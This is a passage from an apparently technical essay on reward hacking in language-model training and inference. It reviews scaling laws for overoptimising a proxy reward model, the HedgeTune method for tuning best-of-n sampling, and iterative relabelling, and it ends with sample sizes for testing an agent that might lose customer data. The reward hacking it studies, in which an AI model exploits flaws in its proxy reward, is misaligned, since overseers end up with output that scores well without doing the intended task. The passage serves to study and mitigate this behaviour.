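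Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

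$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. An agent that knows nothing about other answers can't do better than pick the best of the relevant ones. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow in step with ln(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

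The rule sets the budget less precisely. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the formula's limit is 13.3 nats, but the paper's construction for showing what is achievable needs only about 6.7. With p = 0.001, the limit falls to 6.4. Nobody knows how to measure p, which is a stylised quantity. In the model, an ideal proxy makes a larger budget useless but not harmful, so the theory doesn't predict how quickly a flawed proxy would do damage.

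A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold score across all n. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained about 95 or 96 per cent, slightly below the range in the abstract. Curves in M or √M fitted far worse, but a curve in ln M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. There is therefore good evidence that the peaks grow slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for K.

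### Tuning on held-out true scores

A designer who has true scores for a sample of answers can skip the general law and calculate the best setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces an algorithm called HedgeTune for this purpose. It first converts each proxy score into a percentile u among answers from the reference model, running from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks an answer at percentile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so if r(u) is the average true reward at that percentile, its expected true reward is

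$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

HedgeTune searches for the n at which f stops rising. For softened best-of-n, it searches for the temperature at which true reward and percentile are uncorrelated among the returned answers.

Suppose r(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰. The true reward stays close to the percentile for most answers, reaching about 0.91 at the 95th percentile, and then drops to 0.5 at the very top. The integral gives an expected true reward of n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 50), which peaks at 0.83 when n = 11 and falls to 0.66 at n = 100.

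The paper presents a theorem that, for any bounded, nonnegative true reward, f either keeps moving in one direction or has exactly one turning point. This can't be right as stated, because with r(u) = u − u²⁰ + u⁵⁰⁰⁰, the expected true reward peaks at 0.63 near n = 5, falls to 0.12 near n = 300, and then climbs above 0.9. This r(u) could describe a proxy that is wrong about most high-scoring answers but right about the few best. The claim holds for best-of-n when r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls. A designer who isn't sure that r(u) has this shape should compute f over the whole range of n instead of stopping at the first point where its slope is zero.

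The researchers first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after deliberately reversing the proxy's ranking of the top answers. When the proxy and true rewards conflicted only on the top 5 per cent of answers, softened best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The researchers then trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, using up to 80,000 pairs and, in some runs, labels that were 25 per cent wrong. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was the reference model.

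Those tests used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million gold scores, which no team of human judges could provide. With fewer labels, the estimate becomes unreliable as n grows, because best-of-n picks mostly from the top percentiles. At n = 11, half of its choices come from the top 6 per cent of answers, or about 60 of every 1,000 labelled answers. At n = 100, half come from the top 0.7 per cent, or about seven of every 1,000.

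If the agent only selects among the reference model's answers, a large enough sample covers everything it can do. The tuned setting does not carry over to a model trained by reinforcement learning, because it may learn to write answers the reference model would almost never produce.

### Labels from the new policy

The designer can deal with such changes by collecting true scores as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate the possible gain if training stops k times and people label new answers for a fresh reward model each time. Their reinforcement-learning curve implies an extra gold score of βd ln k for the same total distance d, provided that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. The curve can't hold for very short rounds, so the designer can't keep raising the score by increasing k. In this calculation, extra rounds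 also don't reduce any loss that α captures, such as loss from random noise in the reward model.

Testing the new policy directly also needs fewer trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent loses the customers' data at most once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 trials of the agent without a loss, or 30,000 of the technicians if q is 0.1. But the technicians' log may already exist, whereas trials of the agent expose the company to whatever the agent does. If the agent really loses data once in 100 decisions, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within the first 100 trials. A simulator would avoid the damage, but the result would then depend on the same kind of world model whose errors made the designer cautious.
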